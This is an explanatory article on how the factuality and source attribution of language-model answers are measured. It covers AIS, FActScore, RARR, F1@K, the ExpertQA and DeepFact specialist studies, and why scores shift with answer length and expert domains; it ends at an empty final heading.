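# Why the factuality and attribution of language-model answers are harder in expert domains and long responses

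## What it means to check and attribute an answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on patterns in a very large collection of documents. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and many people now use them to look things up. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are right, and researchers call a confident statement that has no basis a hallucination. In response, developers have added citations so that readers can see where a statement comes from. Researchers have also built scores that count how many of an answer's statements are true, or are supported by a source.

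Much of this work began with general-knowledge questions that an encyclopedia can answer. Doctors, lawyers and engineers ask harder questions, and the answers often run to many sentences. Citation and editing methods that do well on encyclopedia questions often bring smaller improvements on these harder ones. A low score can mean that the answer is wrong, that nobody found a source for it, or that the judge (a person or a program) missed support that was there. Most scores do not show which of these happened.

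### Truth and support

A claim is any statement in an answer that someone can check. Factuality is whether the claim is true, regardless of the source given for it. Attribution is whether that source supports the claim. A claim can be true but unsupported by its source, or supported but false, and there are clear examples in law.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial AI tools for legal research, gives the hypothetical example of an answer that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*. The claim is true, because the Supreme Court recognised the right in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015, but *Miranda* doesn't support it, because that 1966 decision is about the police questioning of suspects. Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the publisher LexisNexis, made the opposite error in an actual answer. It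 gave the "undue burden" test of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current abortion law and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes *Casey* and that no court has overturned. The claim was false, however, because the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A reader who checked only whether the claims were true, or only whether the sources supported them, would miss one of these errors.

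The terms used for checking answers can mislead. Magesh and colleagues call a correct answer "grounded" only if it cites law that governs the question. Computer scientists usually apply the word to any answer that sticks to the documents supplied, whatever their quality. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) mostly avoid the term "fact-checking" for *RARR*, their method for adding sources to finished text, because a claim can match a source that is wrong.

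### Attributable to identified sources

Most attribution scores derive from a standard that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) named "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s* meets this standard if an ordinary reader of *P*, the passage that the system gives as the source, would affirm with some chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

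The statement has to make sense by itself before anyone can put it into the frame. "He was 25 years old" doesn't make sense by itself, but in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, it means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The test applies to that fuller sentence. The definition also fixes a time, because the meaning of a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on when it is said. A paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release date counts as support for his age, even though the reader has to do the subtraction.

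Rashkin and colleagues had human raters judge each text in two stages. The raters first read the text without its source, so that they couldn't use the source to make sense of unclear sentences, and answered whether they could understand everything in it. They then saw the source and answered whether it supported all of the information in the text. One unsupported phrase was enough to fail the whole text. Gao, Dai and colleagues later applied the test to each sentence and averaged the results, so that a partly supported passage earns partial credit.

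The standard is designed to exclude truth and source quality, which other measures have to cover. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that its "ordinary reader" is an idealisation, because a real rater's cultural background and knowledge of the subject affect what a passage seems to support. Their raters could flag a source as too hard to follow without expert knowledge, and the study left flagged ratings out of the scores. This rule is workable for news summaries and table captions, but in medicine or law it could exclude much of the material.

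### The checking procedure

An AIS rating starts with a given source, but checking a whole answer for factuality also requires finding the evidence. The usual procedure is to split the answer into claims, search for evidence on each claim, decide whether the evidence supports it, and combine the verdicts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out this procedure formally.

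*EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields and had specialists judge the answers to their own questions. One answer, for example, advised that acidic water needs a base, such as baking soda or calcium carbonate, to raise its pH.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks answers into atomic facts, short statements that each hold one piece of information, because a single sentence often mixes supported and unsupported material. The water claim would give at least two atomic facts, that baking soda raises the pH and that calcium carbonate does. Malaviya and colleagues kept the whole sentence as the claim because judging smaller units would have cost considerably more.

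Each piece must also be rewritten so that it can be understood alone. For a Japanese benchmark, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had a language model replace pronouns, restore missing relations of time, cause and comparison, and add background that the sentence presupposed. Long answers create more opportunities for error in this step, because a pronoun in the ninth sentence may refer to something in the second, and lists and tables can cause software to misplace sentence boundaries. Many specialist statements hold only under certain conditions. A legal rule, for example, may apply only in one jurisdiction or for one period, and a splitter that drops the condition can turn a true statement into a false one. *ElementCheck* (2026) lists several studies in which the size and faithfulness of the pieces produced by splitting affected the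 later verdicts.

The checker then searches a source such as Wikipedia, web search results or medical literature for evidence on each claim. Evidence on a specialist claim may be missing from that source or hard to find in it. In law, as Magesh and colleagues explain, relevance depends on the court and the date as well as the wording, so a passage that closely resembles the question can be the wrong one. The answer may also be spread across several decisions, and a novel question may have no document that settles it.

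Evidence split across passages is a problem outside law too. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) construct the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Confirming it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only one significant word with the claim, "France", so a search using the claim's own words may well miss it.

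A long answer requires more searches and is more likely to need more evidence than the system's designers allow. Gao, Dai and colleagues allow at most five snippets, each about four sentences long, for a whole passage. They chose that limit after inspecting 30 examples from their own general-purpose test sets, where five snippets were enough. An answer with twenty separate technical claims could easily need more.

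A person can judge whether the evidence supports the claim, but people are slow and expensive, so most large studies use an entailment model, which takes the evidence and the claim and predicts whether the claim follows from the evidence. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) automates the AIS rating this way and calls the automatic version AutoAIS. One commonly used entailment model is named after *TRUE* (2022), which compares automatic consistency measures on 11 datasets with human labels. *TRUE* defines consistency only relative to the source text, regardless of whether the claim is correct in the real world, so an entailment model that accepted the *Reynolds* citation would be correct under that definition.

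For the water claim, the cited passage explained that alkalis raise the pH of a pool and gave baking soda as an example, but it did not mention calcium carbonate. The specialist, who could be expected to know that calcium carbonate is an alkali, marked the claim as completely supported. The entailment model classified the support as absent or partial.

Long explanatory answers often combine several sources, which also makes them harder to check. Another ExpertQA answer listed radiological signs of fetal death, citing one page for gas in the fetus and another for a sign called Deuel's halo. The specialist again accepted the support and the entailment model did not. Such results depend partly on how designers present the evidence to the model. The automatic score in *RARR* uses only the best single snippet for each sentence, so it doesn't count support that only two snippets together provide.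 *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) joins all the passages cited for a sentence into one text before running the model.

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to report the share of claims that the evidence source supports, known as factual precision. Min and colleagues state that this measure assumes nobody would dispute whether a given fact has support, every fact matters equally, and the evidence source does not contradict itself. All three assumptions are harder to meet in specialist subjects. Equal weighting also causes problems in long answers. Niwa and colleagues give the example of a question about whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. The claim that it is free answers the question, while the claim that the hospital may charge for treatment is a useful extra. An unweighted score treats an error in either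 claim the same way, and the direct reply counts for less as the answer includes more extras.

### Claims with no evidence

Sometimes the search finds nothing that confirms or contradicts the claim. Most scoring methods then count it the same as a false claim.

Some scores treat claims that a source refutes the same as claims it doesn't give enough information to judge, partly because they measure only whether the source supports the claim. By the same logic, Gao, Yen and colleagues give a sentence with no citation zero for citation support, which is fair from a reader's point of view because the reader has nothing to check. Combining the categories is also convenient. *TRUE* merges "refuted" and "not enough information" into a single "inconsistent" label, which makes datasets with different labelling schemes comparable and is useful for filtering out unsupported text.

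For biographies, a claim's absence from Wikipedia can also count as evidence against it. One system credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Min and colleagues found no mention of the film on her Wikipedia page or of her on the film's page, and they counted the claim as an error. That seems reasonable, since those pages would normally include a film credit. But the inference depends on how complete Wikipedia's coverage is, so the absence of a particular drug interaction is weak evidence that the interaction does not exist.

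Some recent checkers distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't settle. The instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026) allow the verdict "refuted" only when the evidence states something incompatible with the claim, and require "insufficient" when the evidence does not address it. Without that rule, the paper warns, a naive judge confuses missing evidence with contrary evidence and inflates the rate of false claims. Niwa and colleagues also use three labels. All but 2 of the 1,913 claims in their benchmark had at least one candidate page, and when annotators chose "not enough information", they usually had pages to read but could not settle the claim from them.

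Even a separate label may not show why it was assigned. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a test claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The search found a sentence that contradicts the claim. The model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it put "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage supported that verdict, a validation rule changed it to "not enough information". Anyone who saw only the final label would blame the search for an error the model made when it filled in the verdict.

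### Three ways of producing citations

Citations can come from the model's memory, from a search before it writes, or from a search afterwards. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on text generation with evidence and counts 25 approaches that rely on what the model learned in training and 126 that use outside material.

When a model cites from memory, it writes the references along with the answer, without consulting any sources. Malaviya and colleagues prompted GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to cite web addresses this way. The process doesn't ensure that a cited page exists or that it supports the claim.

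A retrieve-then-write system searches first, then gives the model the question and the search results, with instructions to answer from those results and cite them. This design, commonly called retrieval-augmented generation, accounts for 58% of the outside-evidence approaches in the survey. The model can still add material from memory, ignore the retrieved passages or contradict them. Because the initial search is based on the question, before any claims have been written, a long answer may also include claims that the results don't cover.

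In post-hoc attribution, the model writes first, and a search then looks for sources for what it wrote. This makes up 18% of the outside-evidence approaches, and in most of the rest the user supplies the sources. The search can target each claim, but whatever it finds is not where the claim came from. Some post-hoc systems only attach sources, while *RARR* also edits the text. A language model writes questions about the checkable points in the passage, a web search finds a snippet for each question, and the model revises the passage where it disagrees with a snippet. In one of the worked examples that guide the model, the passage says that a sleeper switches from one nostril to the other every 45 minutes. An article gives about two hours, and the edit changes only that figure. Gao, Dai and colleagues score how much of the original text is preserved as well as attribution, because an editor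 could otherwise get a perfect attribution score by replacing the answer with any document it found.

### The usual test questions

Several sets of general questions recur in this research. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google. *Attributed Question Answering* uses the ones with short answers and checks those answers against Wikipedia. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Mount Wycheproof, a very low Australian peak, would be easy for the Everest climber Edmund Hillary. ELI5 contains questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", mostly how and why questions that need long answers.

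Min and colleagues prompted models with "tell me a bio of" followed by a person's name. They chose biographies because these contain specific, objective statements and because Wikipedia covers people reasonably well and seldom contradicts itself. They warn that their method does not apply where the facts are nuanced, open-ended or debatable, or where texts in the evidence source frequently conflict.

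## How scoring rules respond to the length of an answer

The texts in general-knowledge tests are often very short. Min and colleagues report that the passages in the original *RARR* tests were 18 to 29 words long, while the biographies in their study averaged between 110 and 155 words, or six to ten sentences. Several common scores change when texts grow from two sentences to ten, even if each sentence is as reliable as before.

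### Compounding

Suppose the source supports each sentence of an answer with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Under the original AIS rule of Rashkin and colleagues, a text passes only if the source supports all of it, so an answer of *n* sentences passes with probability 0.9ⁿ. That is 0.90 for one sentence, 0.59 for five and 0.12 for twenty. The average over sentences, which Gao, Dai and colleagues use, has an expected value of 0.9 at any length. The all-or-nothing score can therefore fall from 0.90 to 0.12 solely because the answer is longer.

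The same multiplication applies within a sentence. If a sentence holds three atomic facts and the source supports each with probability 0.9, it supports the whole sentence 73% of the time. The average sentence score therefore falls as sentences hold more facts, but it doesn't change with the number of sentences. This matters for specialist writing, where a single sentence may give a treatment, the patients it suits and an exception. An answer of five such sentences would score 0.9 if a study counted atomic facts, 0.73 if it counted sentences and 0.21 if it judged the answer as a whole.

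These figures assume that unsupported sentences occur independently, and the all-or-nothing score depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose ten answers of ten sentences each contain ten unsupported sentences in total, so the sentence average is 0.9. If all ten are in the same answer, the other nine answers pass and the all-or-nothing score is also 0.9. If each answer has one, none passes and the score is zero. Under independence, the expected score is about 0.35.

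Real errors seem to cluster. In the study by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 atomic facts per sentence, and Wikipedia supported 58% of the facts. If errors were independent, about 89% of sentences of that size would mix supported and unsupported facts, but only 40% did. The comparison is rough, because sentences vary in size and a sentence with one fact cannot be mixed, but the gap is large. Errors probably cluster partly because some subjects are much harder than others. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Within a single biography, the link between errors may be weaker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring facts.

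The calculation also assumes that every part of an answer is equally likely to be wrong. Critics have often applied it to tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of error, a text of 100 tokens is entirely correct only 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes this, partly because long outputs from current models remain more coherent than the calculation predicts. It instead uses two error rates, one for a few key tokens and a much lower one for the rest, which grammar and context largely determine. If only 10 of the 100 tokens had the 1% chance of error and the others had none, 90% of the texts would be correct. By the same reasoning, a sentence that restates an earlier point adds less risk of error than one that gives a new dosage.

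Dependence between errors can also make them compound faster. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks with a definite correct output at each step. The share of fully correct sequences fell faster with length than independent errors would predict, and an error rate that grows with sequence length fitted the results. These tasks are very different from explaining a diagnosis, so the result is weak evidence about expert answers, but it does show that 0.9ⁿ is not a lower bound on the share of fully correct answers.

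### Diluted gains

Averages avoid compounding, but they make the same repair look smaller in a longer answer. An editor that turns one unsupported sentence into a supported one raises the average of an *n*-sentence answer by 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sentences and 0.1 for ten.

Repairs raise the average score less in longer answers only if the number of repairs stays the same as answers grow. If 40% of the sentences start out unsupported and an editor repairs half of those, the average rises by 0.2 whether the answer has five sentences or fifty.

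*RARR* uses at most five snippets as evidence, which may lower the scores of longer answers. If each snippet supported exactly one sentence, a five-sentence answer could score 1.0, but a ten-sentence answer could score at most 0.5 and a twenty-sentence answer at most 0.25. That is the worst case, because one good paragraph about a film may support everything an answer says about it.

An all-or-nothing score may not change when an answer improves. If a ten-sentence answer has three unsupported sentences, fixing two of them leaves the score at zero, and fixing the third raises it to one.

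### Attribution scores for edited answers

Studies of editing methods usually report how well the evidence supports the edited answer (attribution), how much of the original text survives (preservation), and a combination of the two. *Atomic Fact Decomposition Helps Attributed Question Answering* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses two versions of the attribution score, both of which require splitting the answer into clauses. One example has two clauses: that Tom Brady is the player with the most Super Bowl rings, and that he is an American football quarterback who has won six championships. For each clause *cᵢ*, the system searches for evidence on the clause's atomic facts and pools the results into one body of evidence, *Eᵢ*.

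Attribution recall compares each clause with all the evidence gathered for the answer, keeps the highest entailment score and averages the results. For *m* clauses:

Attribution recall = (1/*m*) × Σᵢ max over all *E* of NLI(*E*, *cᵢ*)

NLI(*E*, *c*) is the probability, according to the entailment model, that evidence *E* entails clause *c*. The automatic score in *RARR* has the same form but uses sentences instead of clauses and single snippets instead of pooled evidence.

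Attribution precision is the share of clauses that their own evidence fully entails:

Attribution precision = (number of clauses *cᵢ* that *Eᵢ* entails) / *m*

Precision is stricter than recall in two ways. The entailment model classifies each clause as supported or not, so a clause with partial support scores zero, and evidence gathered for one clause cannot count towards another. Suppose an answer has two clauses. The evidence gathered for the first entails it with probability 0.95 and also entails the second with probability 0.80. The evidence gathered for the second entails it with a probability of only 0.40, which the model classifies as not supported. Recall is (0.95 + 0.80)/2 = 0.875, and precision is 1/2 = 0.5.

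Despite its name, attribution recall is unaffected by facts that the answer should have included but left out. Yan and colleagues describe precision as the proportion of invalid evidence, but their formula counts the valid evidence, so a higher score is better.

The stricter score was introduced because recall can be high simply when there is a lot of evidence. Recall takes a maximum over the documents, so adding another document can raise it but never lower it. Entailment models also make mistakes. If a model had an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each irrelevant document as support, the chance of at least one such error would be 23% with five documents and 64% with twenty. A longer answer usually triggers more searches, and the extra documents push recall up unless the system caps the evidence. With a cap, recall on a long answer is more likely to suffer because some sentences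 have no evidence at all.

Precision doesn't have this problem, but it depends heavily on how a system groups its evidence. A method that returns one snippet per question, without matching snippets to clauses, will have low precision even if the snippets together are adequate. When Yan and colleagues regrouped *RARR*'s evidence by clause, its precision on Natural Questions rose from 0.06 to 0.65, while its recall fell from 0.65 to 0.50.

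### Preservation and the combined scores

The preservation score uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original text *x* into the edited text *y*:

Preservation = 1 − distance(*x*, *y*) / length(*x*), with a minimum of zero

An edit of fixed size lowers preservation less in a longer text. The nostril passage in *RARR* is about 170 characters long. Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" takes seven single-character edits, so preservation is 1 − 7/170, or 0.96. In an answer ten times as long, the same correction would leave preservation at 0.996.

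In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues reject any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half of the original text, because large edits tend to pull the answer towards the snippet and away from what the model wrote. A 50-character edit lowers the score by 0.25 in a passage of 200 characters and by 0.025 in one of 2,000. Ten such edits to the longer passage would also lower its score by 0.25.

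The measure counts character edits regardless of meaning. Inserting "not" into a clinical recommendation adds four characters, counting the space, and barely lowers the preservation score, whatever the answer's length. Gao, Dai and colleagues therefore also asked annotators whether each revision kept the intent of the original. In a second version of the score, a revision keeps its character-based score if annotators judge that it completely preserves the intent, and gets zero otherwise. A longer answer has more places where an edit could change the intent, so this version could fall with length while the automatic one rises.

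The combined scores are harmonic means, which lie closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average does:

Combined score = 2 × attribution × preservation / (attribution + preservation)

Yan and colleagues calculate one version of the combined score with attribution recall and another with attribution precision. In a longer answer, an edit of the same size raises attribution less but also lowers preservation less. Suppose a two-sentence answer of 200 characters has support for one sentence. Its attribution score is 0.5, preservation is 1 before any editing, and the combined score is 0.67. A 40-character edit that repairs the other sentence brings attribution to 1.0 and preservation to 0.80, so the combined score rises to 0.89. A ten-sentence answer of 1,000 characters with support for five sentences also starts at 0.67, but the same repair to one sentence brings attribution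 to 0.6 and preservation to 0.96, so the combined score rises only to 0.74.

Preservation stays near 1 in long answers that receive few edits, which raises the combined score even when attribution is weak. An editor that changes nothing and has an attribution score of 0.4 gets a combined score of 0.57. Looking at preservation and attribution separately is a better way to judge whether a method copes well with long text.

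Fixed thresholds raise a similar difficulty. *PURR* (Chen, Pasupat and colleagues, 2023), which presents a later editing method, classifies an edit as good if attribution rises by more than 0.3 and preservation stays above 0.7. Fully repairing one sentence can meet the attribution requirement in an answer of up to three sentences, but in a four-sentence answer it adds only 0.25, so the edit fails. The paper calls an edit "huge" if preservation is below 0.5, so an editor could rewrite four out of ten sentences from scratch without the edit counting as huge.

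### Precision, recall and F1@K

Scores for editing take the original answer as given, but a study that compares models also has to deal with answers that say very little. Factual precision does not penalise these answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a single correct fact and fifty correct facts both earn a perfect score. Min and colleagues also leave out cases where a model declines to answer, so a model can improve its precision by responding only when the subject is easy.

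If every claim is equally reliable, an answer's average precision doesn't depend on its length. But picking the highest-precision answer from several attempts tends to favor short ones. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer of three claims has a 73% chance of perfect precision, while an answer of thirty has a 4% chance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built training data this way, sampling ten responses to each question and keeping the one with the highest precision. The model trained on these responses gained 10.9 points of precision but gave about a quarter fewer supported facts per answer.

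F1@K counters this by adding a measure of quantity. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted it from an earlier checker called SAFE. If an answer makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then:

Precision *P* = *S*/*T*

Recall *R* = min(1, *S*/*K*)

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or zero if *S* is zero

*K* is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. For each type of question, Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in all the models' answers, and average F1@K over the answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses *K* = 20 for biographies.

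When K is 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1@K is 0.40. An answer with 24 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so its F1@K is 0.89. The longer answer scores more than twice as high despite its six unsupported claims. Which answer is better depends on the reader. Someone who wants an overview of a person's life may well prefer the longer one, but a pharmacist who asks whether two drugs interact may need only three claims, and an answer with three claims, all supported, scores 0.26.

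Substituting for *P* and *R* shows that F1@K equals 2*S*/(*T* + *K*) while *S* is below *K*. Adding one more claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The answer with five correct claims scores 0.40, so it would gain on average from any further claim with more than a 20% chance of support, and tuning a system to this score would therefore reward guessing.

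Above *K*, the incentive to add claims mostly disappears. Because recall cannot exceed 1, an extra claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer. An answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.89, the same as one with 24 out of 30. Scores therefore depend on the choice of *K*, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing it could move the scores of identical responses by more than 0.1.

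A count also doesn't show which facts are missing, as *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) points out. Twenty supported statements about a drug's history would get full recall on a question about its dangers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead retrieves documents for the question, extracts a reference set of facts from them and measures how many the answer covers. Recall then depends on what the search finds, which could be a weakness in a specialist field. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues more simply report the number of supported claims alongside precision, without a *K*.

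Small choices in a formula can make a score depend on the length of an answer. Amatya and colleagues use the precision term *S*/(*T* + 1) in their training reward, where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. The added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims, but they note that it also makes the term increase with the number of claims even at constant precision. When every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.50, an answer with five scores 0.83 and an answer with twenty scores 0.95.

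### The same sentences under different scores

The table applies these rules to answers in which each sentence is 100 characters long, makes one claim, and has a 0.9 probability of being supported, independently of the other sentences.

| Measure | 1 sentence | 5 sentences | 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that every sentence has support | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Average support per sentence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
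| Average F1@K, with *K* = 20 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Gain in the average from repairing one sentence | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Preservation after one 40-character edit | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Longer answers tend to score lower under all-or-nothing scoring. They tend to score higher under F1@K, up to *K* supported facts, and under preservation when the amount of editing is fixed. Two studies that use different scoring rules could therefore report opposite trends for equally reliable text.

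Measures of general answer quality also vary with length. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) sorted answers into five equal groups by length. Scores on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, two automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer, tended to fall as answers got longer. Language-model judges were less likely to give low marks to long answers, but human ratings did not show this pattern. Adding such a judge to a precision score may stop a system from giving one-line answers, but it can also reward answers simply for being long.

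## Specialists judging answers to their own questions

Every score in the previous section depends on a verdict on each claim, and few people are qualified to give that verdict on a specialist question. For ExpertQA, Malaviya and colleagues asked the specialists who had written the questions to judge the answers. Later studies still reuse its questions and labels, but the systems it tested ran on GPT-4 and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot of the time, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. The kinds of failure the specialists found and the reliability of their verdicts are of more lasting interest.

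### The questions

Malaviya and colleagues recruited participants from 26 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants needed formal education in their field and at least three years of work in it. Each wrote five questions that had come up at work or that they were curious about. The researchers asked for difficult technical questions that a single web page might not answer completely. One participant in medicine described a 48-year-old woman's oesophageal tumour and asked for its stage and the possible treatments. A participant in music asked which exercises would suit a teenager with puberphonia, a voice that stays high after puberty.

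At least two of each person's five questions had to describe a hypothetical situation, and this was the most common type, with 853 of the 2,177 questions. Participants labelled only 444 questions as having a single unambiguous answer, and 207 as requests for an opinion. Most questions therefore had no short reference answer to compare a model's answer with, unlike the Natural Questions items used in earlier attribution studies.

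The paper gives two participant counts, 524 and 484, without explaining the difference. The larger is the number of people who wrote questions. Of these, 92%, or about 482, went on to judge an answer to at least one of their own questions, so 484 is probably the number who completed both stages.

### The systems and the judgements

Each question went to one of six systems, which together covered the three ways of producing citations described earlier. Two systems searched Google, and two searched Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages.

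| System | Answers judged | Share of questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, citing from memory | 174 | 0% |
| Bing Chat | 470 | 0.01% |
| Retrieve-then-write, Sphere | 279 | 37.9% |
| Retrieve-then-write, Google | 452 | 22.7% |
| Post-hoc attribution, Sphere | 403 | 0% |
| Post-hoc attribution, Google | 399 | 0% |

The specialists rated how useful each answer was. For each claim, they then rated whether it was correct, relevant and in need of a citation, whether the cited evidence supported it, and whether its source was reliable. They then edited the claim to make it correct and supported. The answers averaged 5.8 claims and 152 tokens, or a little over 100 words. The biographies in the *FActScore* study were at least as long, so length alone is unlikely to explain why support was harder to find.

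To judge support, specialists considered all the cited passages together and could take common-sense facts for granted. To judge correctness, they could use their own knowledge, the evidence and a little browsing. They rated correctness on a five-point scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect", and could choose "definitely correct" only if they were certain about every word of the sentence.

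Specialists were also told to spend no more than two or three minutes checking whether a claim was correct. They took 13.8 minutes per answer on average, or about 2.4 minutes per claim for all the ratings and editing. Some claims need longer than that. In one example from the study's interface, a law specialist asked whether a court can ever consider illegally obtained evidence. The answer quoted a rule from *James v. Illinois* and added that two further cases had reaffirmed it, *United States v. Havens* and "446 US 620 United States v. J Havens". These are the same case, which the Supreme Court decided in 1980, ten years before *James*. It cannot have reaffirmed *James*, which quotes the rule from *Havens*. But the cited passage includes the words "We reaffirm", so someone skimming for support could easily accept the claim.

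### What the specialists found

Specialists judged that 87–89% of the answers GPT-4 wrote without searching were useful, compared with 73–80% of those from Bing Chat and the retrieve-then-write systems. Malaviya and colleagues suggest the systems that searched did slightly worse because the passages they retrieved were not always relevant.

Specialists rated just over half of the claims definitely correct, but in many fields they rated more than 85% either definitely or probably correct. They were therefore unsure about many of the remaining claims, rather than convinced they were wrong. Malaviya and colleagues point out that it is hard to be confident about a claim after such a short check.

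In medicine and law, where mistakes can do the most harm, answers were weaker on support than on correctness. About 35% of medical claims and 31% of legal claims had incomplete support. The paper calls these "incomplete attributions" in one place and "unsupported claims" in another, so it is unclear whether the figures include claims with no citation. About 51% of medical claims cited sources that specialists did not rate reliable. This figure appears to include sources given the middle rating, "somewhat reliable", as well as those specialists would not trust at all.

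The failures depended on how a system produced its citations:

- GPT-4 citing from memory chose plausible websites, such as NASA's for astronomy, but more than 60% of the time the page's content did not match the claim. Many links were also broken, which is why the study includes fewer of its answers.
- Retrieve-then-write systems often gave complete support when they cited something, but they left 18% of the claims that needed a citation without one.
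- Post-hoc systems attached a source to every claim by design, and more of those sources gave only incomplete support. These systems searched with the claim alone, so the search lacked the context of the question and the rest of the answer.

Specialists also judged that 30–40% of claims were not very relevant. Some only restated the question or gave a simple fact. Such claims are probably easier to get right than a treatment recommendation, so they may raise an answer's average correctness above that of its useful claims.

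### Why sources fell short

Malaviya and colleagues attribute much of the incomplete support to the subject matter. Specialist claims are narrow and few people write about them, so a reliable web page that supports every part of a claim is hard to find. This would explain why specialists could judge a claim correct but its source inadequate.

The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't show how often a suitable page was missing and how often the search failed to find it. The systems retrieved only five passages from Sphere or ten results from Google, and specialists did not have to replace a bad source with a better one. The collection clearly made some difference, since Google results received much better reliability ratings overall. For a question about breast cancer, one system retrieved a blog comment from Sphere. The specialists were also asked to write questions that a single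 page might not answer, which made the problem more likely.

ExpertQA has no comparison set of ordinary encyclopedia questions, answered by the same six systems and judged by people under the same rules, so it can't show how much of the 35% is due to medicine being a specialist subject. It also can't show much about long answers, because Malaviya and colleagues limited each answer to ten claims.

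They also left out the questions that a system declined to answer, which probably raises the scores of the retrieve-then-write systems. Only these systems had instructions to say "I don't know" when the retrieved passages were insufficient, and they did so for 23% of questions with Google and 38% with Sphere. The questions they declined were probably those with the poorest evidence. Suppose a system has support for 80% of its claims on the 62% of questions it answers, but would have support for only 50% on the rest. Its score would be 69% if it answered every question at the same length. Comparisons between systems are also imprecise because each system answered a different set of questions.

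Finally, most claims have only one specialist's verdict. Malaviya and colleagues reviewed the labels for 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, fields in which they had expertise. For most types of label, they agreed with the specialists more than 85% of the time. But they could see the specialists' labels as they reviewed them, and people tend to accept a reasonable judgement they have already been shown. A stricter test would give the specialists claims whose correct labels only the researchers knew in advance.

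### Hidden test claims

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on deep research reports, long documents that AI agents write after searching many sources. They recruited PhD students who had each published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they would be checking. The fields included control theory, public health and education. Each specialist proposed six research questions, received a report on each, and chose the three they felt most confident checking. The test set had 15 reports, which implies only five specialists.

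The specialists checked about 40 claims per report, with preference given to important claims and those an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. They had to judge each claim against the wider literature, regardless of which source the report cited. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests, and full payment depended on passing them. Of the 143 hidden tests, 23 were genuine claims that the researchers had checked against the cited source, and the other 120 were sentences they had altered to make them wrong.

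The alterations imitated errors that the researchers had seen in real reports. One swapped the names in a sentence that credited one finding on antibiotic resistance to Guo and another to Forsberg. Another changed a frequency from about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. A third changed a sentence about learners on the language app Duolingo, making persistence the primary factor associated with better listening scores instead of one of several.

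Working without AI help, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. Of the 143 claims, 120 had been altered to contain errors and 23 were genuine. The specialists missed between 33 and 56 of the altered claims (28% to 47%), depending on how many of their 56 wrong verdicts were about genuine claims. All the claims were in their own fields and came from reports they had chosen themselves.

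The 60.8% score is easy to misread because so many of the test claims were false. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%. The specialists did not know the proportions, and in normal work they could reasonably expect more true claims than false ones. In the rest of the test set, the final labels marked 27% of claims as unsupported. A reviewer who accepted every sound claim and caught 53% of the false ones would score 61% on the hidden tests but about 87% on claims with that more natural mix. The altered claims are therefore good evidence that specialists miss errors, but they don't show that 39% of specialists' verdicts on ordinary claims are wrong. It is also unclear whether a planted error is as hard to spot as one that a model makes itself.

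### Auditing a model's evidence

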